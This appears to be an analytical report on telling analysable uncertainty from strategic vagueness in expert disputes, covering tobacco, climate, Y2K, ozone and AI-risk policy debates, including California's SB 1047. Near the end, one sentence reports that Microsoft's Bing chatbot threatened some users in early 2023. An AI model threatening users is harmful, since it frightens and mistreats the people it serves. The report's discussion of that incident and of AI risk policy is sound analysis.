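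Disagreement can influence people even when it is largely invented. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which some of 755 Americans saw a discredited petition claiming that 31,487 American scientists denied that humans were changing the climate. Those who saw the petition estimated that 63% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, compared with 72% in the control group. The true figure is above 97%. Support for action was only slightly lower among those who saw the petition, at 5.24 compared with 5.44 on the rating scale. The petition's number sounds impressive partly because the petition gives no total, so readers cannot tell what share of scientists signed.

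Telling people about a real consensus can work in the other direction. According to *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people who read about that consensus supported vaccines more than a control group of 43 did (*d* = 0.44). But agreement may not persuade people who suspect the experts all started on the same side. *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive* reports that strong expert agreement in favour of President Obama's health care law carried no extra weight with readers, who assumed the experts were mostly Democrats. It did once they learned that half of the experts were Republicans. This is sensible, because agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who might have been expected to disagree.

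### The case against policing doubt

The philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The fight against doubt*, concluded that three proposed ways to recognise harmful dissenters are flawed. Dissenters would be given less attention if they argued in bad faith, broke the rules of science or imposed unfair risks on other people. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also concluded that the usual remedies for misleading doubt could make matters worse.

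Outsiders can rarely be sure that someone is arguing in bad faith, and a paid critic may still find a real mistake. The rules of science are also open to dispute. In an earlier paper, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) rejected the requirements that dissenters respond to criticism and share some standards for judging theories. A stubborn scientist may ignore every critic and still be right, and some dissenters are challenging the standards themselves.

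The test of unfair risk comes largely from Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, who argued in 2015 that dissent is harmful when, among other conditions, it violates accepted research standards and leaves the public rather than producers to bear the consequences of error. But people disagree about which risks are fair, so anyone applying this test would be making a political judgment about who may speak. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that people have good reason to believe them even when dissenters disagree.

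Leuschner replied in 2018 that revealing manufactured dissent is different from suppressing dissent, and that the public needs someone to reveal it. The argument is convincing when there is evidence like the tobacco companies' memos, but most disputes have no such archive. Another option is to address the selection of results instead of the dissenters. If every laboratory had to register its studies before running them, anyone could see how many results a company had left out. The rule would apply to all researchers, so nobody would have to guess which ones were dishonest.

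Research on threat inflation gives another reason to be cautious about ignoring small minorities of experts. Kaufmann complained that there was too little dissent before the Iraq war, and the State Department analysts who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme turned out to be right. Routinely ignoring such minorities would have helped the public in the tobacco dispute, but it would have made the mistake about Iraq even harder to correct.

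### Motive and truth

Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest can undermine their claim as much as pointing out a flaw in the research. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed 439 students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, some of them followed by criticism. Support for a claim fell about as much when students read that the researcher had a financial interest in the result (*d* = 0.41) as when they read that the study had a flaw, such as lacking a control group (*d* = 0.44).

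This can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is harmful, and then a scientist calls it safe. If the listener assumes that scientists call 90% of safe products and 20% of harmful products safe, their estimate of the chance of harm should fall to about 9%. The listener then learns that the manufacturer pays this scientist, who would have called the product safe in either case. The statement is therefore not evidence of safety or of harm, so the estimate should return to 30% but not rise above it.

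A company's private papers can raise the figure if they record what its own scientists found about the product. Papers that set out a plan to spread doubt are mainly evidence about the people who made the plan.

People may also overlook a motive that nobody points out. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) wrote short news articles in which an expert disputed a scientist's claim. Some of these critics had an obvious stake, such as one who worked for a maker of weight-loss pills. Students took this into account to some extent, but 110 people recruited online and 105 from the general Australian public largely did not.

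A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, such as which studies exist or what a secret report contains, and much less when they can check the whole argument themselves. Cornfield's calculation, for example, would have answered Fisher just as well if Fisher had never taken the tobacco manufacturers' money.

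## Tests for telling analysable uncertainty from strategic vagueness

Listeners who can check an argument need not guess at the speaker's motives. Uncertainty is analysable if someone can put limits on it, compare it with the point at which a decision would change, or name an observation that would reduce it, none of which is possible with a strategically vague claim.

Seven tests can help to separate analysable uncertainty from strategic vagueness. The set is new to this report. It draws on work in decision analysis, intelligence analysis, epidemiology, psychology and economics, and on the four disputes already described. Nobody has measured how well the tests work together.

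### Specification: could a stranger tell later whether the claim was right?

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but has no judgment. A claim is clear if the clairvoyant could call it true or false without asking what the speaker meant. "Traffic will get worse" fails this test, while "the average drive across the city at 8 a.m. will take over 40 minutes in 2030" passes. The speaker has to state the probability separately. As Howard noted in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)*, the clairvoyant cannot supply it, because someone who knows how a coin will land would not give heads a 50% chance.

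Words are a poor way to state a probability. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, which jolted a senior State Department official who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed tying a few terms to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

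In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. When a forecasting company asked people at a workshop what "fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says "could" and "might" can mean anything from about 10% to 85%, which lets pundits sound bold without risking a mistake.

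In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded the percentages into broad categories like those behind common phrases for probability. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This counts against the objection, made by many analysts, that numbers give hunches a false air of rigour.

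Rounding the tournament's forecasts could have made them more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives some events a 60% chance and an equal number a 90% chance. A common score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the two groups of events happen 60% and 90% of the time, the average score is 0.165, and replacing both forecasts with 75% worsens it to 0.1875. If both groups instead happen 75% of the time, the forecaster's distinction was guesswork, and the same rounding improves the score from 0.21 to 0.1875. Rounding made the tournament's forecasts less accurate, which is evidence that the forecasters' finer distinctions reflected real differences in probability. This result is weaker evidence about dangers decades away, because the tournament's questions had deadlines and clear outcomes.

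A vague forecast is not necessarily dishonest, since most published forecasts are vague. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a way to score such forecasts by the probability their wording seems to imply. A precise forecast can also be badly wrong, as Edward Yardeni's was when he put the chance of a severe recession in 2000 at 70%.

### Size: how large must the unknown be to change the conclusion?

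This test involves finding how large the unknown would have to be to change the conclusion, then judging whether it could plausibly be that large. Cornfield's bound on Fisher's hypothetical smoking gene is the model for this approach.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply the modern version to infant feeding. In one study, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were exclusively breastfed. The researchers had allowed for family income and education but not for smoking. If smoking made such deaths four times as likely and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could account for a factor of at most:

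(4 × 2) / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6

That would still leave a ratio of 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would need an association of about 7.2 with both formula feeding and death.

Breastfed children also had a 20% lower risk of leukaemia, but an unmeasured factor could explain that result if it were associated with both breastfeeding and leukaemia by risk ratios of only 1.8 each. Ordinary differences between families can be that large, so the objection that some factors went unmeasured is strong here, though it is weak against the first finding.

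As with smoking, the arithmetic covers only hidden factors, and more elaborate versions depend on further choices. *The impossible confounder* considers a study in which vaccinated people had 8% of the COVID-19 risk of unvaccinated people. Even after allowing for extreme hidden factors, it gives only a 3.9% probability that one could explain the result. That percentage depends on which factors the researchers chose to allow for. Under Cornfield's simpler bound, which doesn't depend on that choice, a protective factor would have to be at least 12.5 times as common among the vaccinated to explain the result.

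### Symmetry: would the speaker accept the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion?

Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief who tells each rancher that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow he took is no longer the rancher's. Heraclitus abandons this theory when he wants the bank to return his deposit. Alexander's real example is a commentator who opposed humanitarian air strikes because the money would save more lives if spent on preventing malaria. Hardly any government programme could meet that standard, and Alexander doubts that the commentator would apply it to public television.

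The test is useful for listeners too. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which people judged new evidence on a social issue or tested an impression of someone's personality. Asking them to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. Someone reading a study could ask whether the same methods would have seemed good enough if the result had been the reverse.

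Different standards of evidence can still be fair when one error would do more harm than the other. A regulator who wants better evidence for releasing a drug than for delaying it by a month passes the test by stating that difference in harm. A statistician who finds the evidence for nearly everything too weak also passes, and Alexander does not object to that position, but it is little help to a minister who has to decide within days.

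### Resolution: what would change the speaker's mind?

A speaker who is waiting for information should be able to name it and should be helping to get it. This test comes from Arrow and Fisher's analysis of irreversible decisions and from decision analysts' idea of the value of clairvoyance, the most someone should pay a clairvoyant for an answer.

In the earlier example, a precaution costs 10 units and the danger has a 20% chance of being real. Without more information, the best choice is to pay the 10. If the clairvoyant could reveal the truth at once, people would pay only when the danger was real, at an expected cost of 2, so the answer is worth up to 8 units. It is hard to believe an industry that calls such a question too uncertain for regulation but will spend nothing to settle it, or officials who call a threat too urgent to study.

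Funding research is weak evidence that someone wants to resolve an uncertainty, as the cigarette companies' research showed. Reluctance to publish is also ambiguous, since a biodefence official may have a good reason to keep a weakness in the water supply secret. Someone who fears a single rare event may be unable to name any observation that would settle the question before the event happens.

### Stability: does the standard of proof move as evidence arrives?

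Alexander describes a "Science Czar" who reviews studies of the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps, he asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomised trial, and once they have supplied both, he worries about unpublished failures. Each objection is sensible, but he reveals a double standard when he accepts a weak, statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio because it points the other way.

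*Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* describes the tactic of simply demanding proof, which lets a critic avoid ever accepting an answer. In *Denialism*, Diethelm and McKee (2009) call this creating impossible expectations, and cite people who reject climate science because no accurate temperature records exist from before the thermometer. They list it as one of five marks of denialism, along with conspiracy theories, fake experts, selective evidence and faulty logic.

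A standard can be fixed and still be self-serving. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris promoted rules called Good Epidemiological Practice, under which an odds ratio of 2 or less, meaning roughly a doubled risk at most, would not count as strong evidence of cause. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 20% to 30%, so under this rule that finding would not have counted as strong evidence, however many studies confirmed it. No epidemiological body would adopt the rule. It was plausible because hidden factors do explain weak associations more easily than strong ones, but a fixed cut-off ignores evidence that rules those factors out.

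A standard of evidence can be honest or rigged whether it stays the same or rises. Researchers who discover a new source of error should ask for studies that avoid it, provided they also recheck the studies they liked for the same error.

### Consistency: do private estimates and conduct match public statements?

This test is to compare what people say in public with what they write to colleagues and what they buy, insure or avoid. The comparison provides the most direct evidence of strategy, since public vagueness is much more suspicious when the speaker has a precise private estimate. According to a Project Syndicate commentary, tobacco companies spent 50 years employing scientists who stated, sometimes under oath, that they did not believe the evidence of harm. Because those statements were about belief, only private records or conduct could contradict them.

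Comparing private estimates with public statements can mislead, as the Bay of Pigs shows. The Joint Chiefs had a private estimate of 30% and a vaguer, rosier public phrase, "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good", so the mismatch may not have been the deception it resembles. Friedman and colleagues note that the misunderstanding still troubled him in 1977. In a large company, employees disagree, so one scientist's memo does not necessarily reflect the board's view. Outsiders also usually see private papers only after a leak or a lawsuit, so the papers they can compare come mostly from organisations that had a leak or were sued.

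### Decision: does the recommended action follow from a stated range and cost?

CeMMAP's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), a set of lecture slides on how governments choose policies, states that the aim of maximising social welfare has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as welfare, which actions are possible, and what people know about the results of each action. "We must act now" and "we must not rush" both fail this test because neither specifies an action.

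A speaker describing analysable uncertainty gives a range of probabilities for the harm, the cost of a particular measure and the loss it would prevent. Listeners can then compare the range with the break-even probability, at which the measure's cost equals the expected loss it would prevent. If the range includes the break-even probability, an honest speaker says so or looks for a measure that does reasonably well at both ends of the range.

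Tidy figures can hide a disagreement about values rather than uncertainty. Two people may agree on every probability and still disagree about how much a death in the next century should count today. More research will not settle that, although either of them may find it easier to call for more research than to defend their own judgment.

### How the four disputes score

The table applies the tests to individual speakers because people on every side of these disputes disagreed among themselves. A question mark means there is too little evidence, and a dash means the speaker recommended no policy.

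| Speaker | Specification | Size | Symmetry | Resolution | Stability | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco:** cigarette companies, 1954–1972 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Tobacco:** researchers and health officials, 1950–1964 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | partly |
| **Climate:** Singer, 1990–2007 | partly | no | no | partly | no | ? | partly |
| **Climate:** IPCC, 1990–2021 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | ? | — |
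| **Year 2000:** Yardeni, 1998–2000 | yes | no | no | yes | partly | ? | partly |
| **Year 2000:** Anderson, 1998–1999 | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | ? | partly |
| **Bioterrorism:** Graham's commission, 2008–2010 | partly | no | ? | partly | ? | ? | no |
| **Bioterrorism:** Leitenberg, 2005 | no | partly | partly | partly | ? | ? | partly |

These scores are judgments, and a different reader could reasonably move several of them by one step. Some need explaining:

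- Singer fails on symmetry because he accepted a natural cycle on much weaker evidence than he demanded for greenhouse warming.
- The IPCC gets only "partly" on symmetry because it let through the badly sourced claim about Himalayan glaciers.
- Yardeni fails on symmetry because he treated missing information only as bad news.
- Leitenberg fails on specification because he attacked other people's estimates of bioterrorism without offering a probability of his own.

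Choosing other speakers would change the results. Al Gore, for example, would pass the specification test with his claim about Arctic ice. Replacing Singer with Exxon would turn one of the question marks in the consistency column into a definite score. Only the cigarette companies have one now, because a court examined their files.

The tests measure how easily other people can check an argument, and the scores do not track who turned out to be right. Yardeni passes two tests outright but was badly wrong, while Leitenberg's doubts have held up so far even though he passes none outright. Adding up the passes would be a mistake because the tests overlap. For example, a speaker who never names an observation that would settle the question cannot be caught changing the standard.

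### A case not used to build the tests: ozone, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere. There, strong sunlight breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

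1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
2. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to attack more ozone.

One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any ozone loss or knew how large it would be, but the claim was easy to test. If Molina and Rowland were right, CFCs should become scarcer with height in the stratosphere, and chlorine monoxide should be present there. Balloon flights confirmed both within about two years.

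The size of the eventual loss stayed uncertain for much longer. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 7% in 1976, with a range of 2% to 20%. As laboratories remeasured the reactions, the Academy revised its estimate to about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The Academy does well on the stability test because it published the lower figures as readily as the higher ones.

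DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making the chemicals if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements. This partly passes the resolution test and goes further than the cigarette companies ever did. DuPont named the kind of evidence that would change its mind, although it did not define "credible", and the industry paid for atmospheric measurements that could have counted against it.

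Both sides did worse on the symmetry test. Manufacturers opposed further American limits in 1980, just after the estimated loss had more than doubled, and later cited the falling estimates as a reason to relax. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force new limits in 1984, when the estimate was at its lowest. Either side could defend its position on cost, but the estimate seems to have had little influence on either of them.

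Governments handled the decision in stages. From 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use and had cheap substitutes. It did not extend the ban to refrigeration, where replacements would have been expensive. Even the low end of the Academy's range could justify the spray-can ban, while the decision on refrigeration could wait for better evidence.

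In May 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Researchers proposed three explanations, and each implied something different that an aircraft could measure. If chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide should be abundant where ozone was scarce. If the solar cycle was responsible, nitrogen oxides should be abundant. If a change in air currents was responsible, air should be rising from below. Flights from southern Chile in August and September 1987 found the chlorine pattern.

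Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, two weeks before the scientists announced those results. The treaty was to halve CFC production by the end of the century, with a scientific review at least every four years. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, but the treaty would still have been worth its cost if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. DuPont said in March 1988 that it would end production, nine days after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere.

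In 1975 the tests would have correctly shown that evidence could settle this dispute. They would not have given any warning of the Antarctic hole, because a claim can be specific, stable and honestly revised even if it leaves out the most important factor. The models behind the official ranges left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, so even the 20% upper limit was far too low for Antarctica in spring.

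### Hindsight, famous cases and new subjects

The ozone case is also an easy one, because its outcome is known and it was chosen partly for its testable science. Hindsight can affect how people score old disputes. "No proof" sounds more evasive to people who know that cigarettes kill than it did in January 1954. A fairer trial would give several people the original statements with names and dates removed, then compare their scores. They might still disagree. Kent's colleagues differed by up to 60 percentage points on the probability expressed by a sentence they had approved themselves.

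Famous cases are an unrepresentative sample. People remember the tobacco dispute because the companies were wrong and a court exposed them, but they seldom discuss disputes in which the doubters were right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but Congress postponed the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. Someone who distrusted any industry request for more research because of tobacco would have wrongly dismissed the doubts about saccharin's risk.

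In *The Denialism Frame*, West (2016) calls Diethelm and McKee's way of identifying denialism "inadequately testable". Their checklist presupposes an overwhelming scientific consensus, so it does not help where experts are still divided. They also advise shifting the debate from the subject to the denialists' tactics, which is risky if the label is wrong. The seven tests need no consensus and apply to both sides, but they can be abused in a similar way, because a determined critic can find a test that the other side fails for almost any argument. Scoring one's own side first gives some protection against this.

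Honest people are most likely to struggle to give a probability when a subject is new. Howard (2004), in *Speaking of Decisions*, wanted to abandon any distinction between risk and uncertainty, which suggests that speakers should always give one. Others allow exceptions. When asked for the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, Tetlock could say only that it was between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and forbade strengthening it with "serious" or "distinct".

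A speaker in that position can still pass some of the tests. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. They gave no probability and acknowledged that the danger was only potential, so they fail the tests of specification and size. But they proposed a meeting to decide what to do, and held it in California seven months later. They also stood to lose from the pause, because it covered their own kind of research. The US government issued strict safety rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

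## AI, 2023 to 2026: uncertainty as a reason to wait

The scientists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 could not say how likely an accident was. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) cannot say how large its existential risk is, meaning the chance that it will cause human extinction or something comparably final. Some of them conclude that governments should not restrict AI until more is known. Cigarette companies used the same form of argument, but several of the people who apply it to AI have no stake in the industry, and some supply premises that the cigarette companies left out.

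### A future nobody can foresee

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody in the early days of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to. He expects AI to be just as disruptive and just as hard to predict. His answer is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments about disaster, because it is easier to describe how a society ends than how it adapts, so people who keep reasoning about an unfamiliar future tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

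Agnosticism alone is no reason to go ahead, and Cowen adds other premises. He argues that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so a pause could not preserve it, that China might develop the technology first if the United States held back, and that AI might help with other dangers to humanity. He also supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it. His premises are the best part of his case because they compare going ahead with a realistic alternative. But they are forecasts, and if nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, Cowen cannot know that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as he expects.

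Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander considered three possible better versions of Cowen's argument and rejected them all.

One argument is that hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone, so the chance that AI will do so is low unless someone has strong evidence otherwise. Alexander answered that the result depends on the comparison. None of roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, but by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of something that has happened *s* times in *n* cases as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of extinction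 is then 1/102, or about 1%, based on the inventions, and 13/14, or about 93%, based on the ancestors. The second comparison is shaky, because a species can also disappear by gradually evolving into another, but the first isn't obviously right either.

In another version, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it gets a 1% chance. Alexander objected that this assumes the outcomes are equally likely and equally specific, and that anyone could lower the estimate further by inventing more outcomes. In the last version, a scenario is considered impossible until someone proves it, which is the argument from ignorance.

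Alexander then proposed his own default, a 50% chance for any statement about which someone is totally uncertain, such as "bloxors are greeblic". His objection to counting outcomes applies to this default too, because "greeblic or not" is also a list of outcomes. Giving 50% each to extinction, lasting prosperity and little change would add up to 150%, the same problem as with the colours of Keynes's unseen book.

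Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% instead of using the default, but he does not give his reasons in this reply. His criticism of Cowen holds despite the problem with the default, because anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" has made an estimate and needs grounds for it. But Alexander barely discusses Cowen's claim that a pause would not preserve the status quo, which matters more to the decision than whether the risk is 1% or 33%.

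### Probabilities without a basis

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more carefully, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a government cannot justify restricting people's freedom with a probability that nobody can explain. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they find no good explanation for the estimates of existential risk from AI.

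A forecaster could base a probability on similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The forecaster could also derive it from a theory. Astronomers combine these methods for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The forecaster must therefore rely on judgment, which listeners might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

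Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record would reveal little about how well they predict rare disasters. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores that the first is better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule. This is a good reason to doubt high estimates from people who have forecast elections and wars well, but it also means that a good record cannot show that someone's very low estimate is right.

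They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report a figure near the top. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Reporting the average, about 2.8%, earns the best expected score, even though it is higher than three of the four possibilities. But the average is also the figure needed to compare expected costs, so it is hardly a distortion for that purpose.

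Their main evidence of unreliability is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the policy. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $0.5 billion would prevent 1% of the risk, and a halt to AI development that costs $5 trillion would prevent all of it. These costs and effects are invented, but the probabilities come from the tournament:

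| Estimate of the risk | Expected loss prevented by the rule | Expected loss prevented by the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (lower quartile of AI experts) | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |
| 0.38% (median forecaster) | $3.8 billion | $380 billion |
| 3% (median AI expert) | $30 billion | $3 trillion |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | $120 billion | $12 trillion |

The break-even probability is 0.05% for the rule and 5% for the halt, so the rule is worth adopting under all four estimates and the halt only under the highest. A forecaster who puts the risk near zero would reject both. Someone who counts every person who might ever be born could favour the halt at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what people do.

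*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. It makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself and favours resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people who report software flaws in hospitals and power grids. It adds that restricting the leading companies would gain little time, because freely downloadable models are only months behind.

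These measures mainly address criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. It is less clear how they would help if people lost control of a highly capable system. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in resilience, so the realistic alternative to restrictions may be much weaker than the one they describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond their own argument in their 2024 essay when they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader commented that uncertainty applies to both sides, and that this claim needs evidence too. They discuss only why forecasters might exaggerate, on the grounds that people who want to limit freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

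### The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes from very large AI models. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and could have made them liable for some disasters.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to SB 1047 in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. She and other Californian members of Congress later urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, saying it offered "very little public safety benefit", according to Government Technology. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024),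 from an industry coalition, called the feared harms "theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties.

The lack of past casualties was weak evidence against the bill, because its supporters were worried about models that did not exist yet and so could not have hurt anyone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote of severe risks from "the next generation of AI". NetChoice also quoted research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if the research was right, a person could still misuse a model to build a weapon, a risk the bill was partly meant to address.

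Lofgren had a better argument about safety testing. The bill relied on federal guidance that had not been written and on tests that could not reliably show whether a model was dangerous. This matters because a precaution that may not work has a higher break-even probability.

Lofgren and NetChoice were less strict about evidence for the harm the bill might do. Lofgren said companies might leave California or withhold their models, and gave one example, Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. NetChoice called the damage to California's economy "all too real", although the bill had not become law and its costs were as theoretical as the harms it was meant to prevent.

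Newsom vetoed the bill that September but rejected the argument that government should wait for proof of harm, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but did not explain what that would involve or what result would justify a law.

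In a statement from California Senate District 11, Wiener mocked the message's claims that the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the risks were urgent but required caution. The claims in each pair are compatible. A rule can cover models it should leave out while missing others it should cover, and an urgent danger can still justify a short delay if it will lead to a better rule. Newsom also asked three experts to report on how California should govern the technology, which gave his delay a purpose.

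### How much evidence is enough?

After the veto, the venture capitalist Martin Casado proposed in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments write new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk. Researchers generally use this term for the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If one attack in 1,000 would succeed without AI and two in 1,000 with it, the marginal risk is one in 1,000, because the other attack would have succeeded anyway.

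This is a sensible way to measure a risk but an incomplete rule for deciding when to act. Casado does not say how much marginal risk would justify a new law, who should measure it, or what governments should do if the research takes ten years. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model that many people called too dangerous to release, was followed by far more powerful models with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". But a false alarm about a weak model is little evidence that strong ones are safe. By 2026 even Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions, thought that AI's ability to find software flaws put poorly defended hospitals and power grids at real risk.

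Casado's reasoning about marginal risk also applies to regulation. The leading developers had already promised to carry out risk assessments, so a law requiring them would add less cost than its critics implied. Casado invests in technology companies at Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune (2024) quotes him saying "clearly I've got a bias". He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on.

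In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), seventeen researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. This condition is reasonable because a mistaken policy does more harm when it is hard to reverse. A version of the statement from Stanford RegLab called for a better understanding of the risks, more transparency about how companies design models, and ways to monitor harm after release. The researchers did not say how much evidence would justify a highly committal policy.

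### Rules that limit and rules that inform

The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting that evidence. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce information.

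They list fifteen goals, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine and partly met five, while the United States fully met one, by having an institute that studies AI risks.

Such rules may be necessary partly because of companies' incentives. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help someone who sues them. If the law requires every developer to keep records of these dangers, a developer gains less by staying ignorant.

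Casper and colleagues add that a clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that it was safe.

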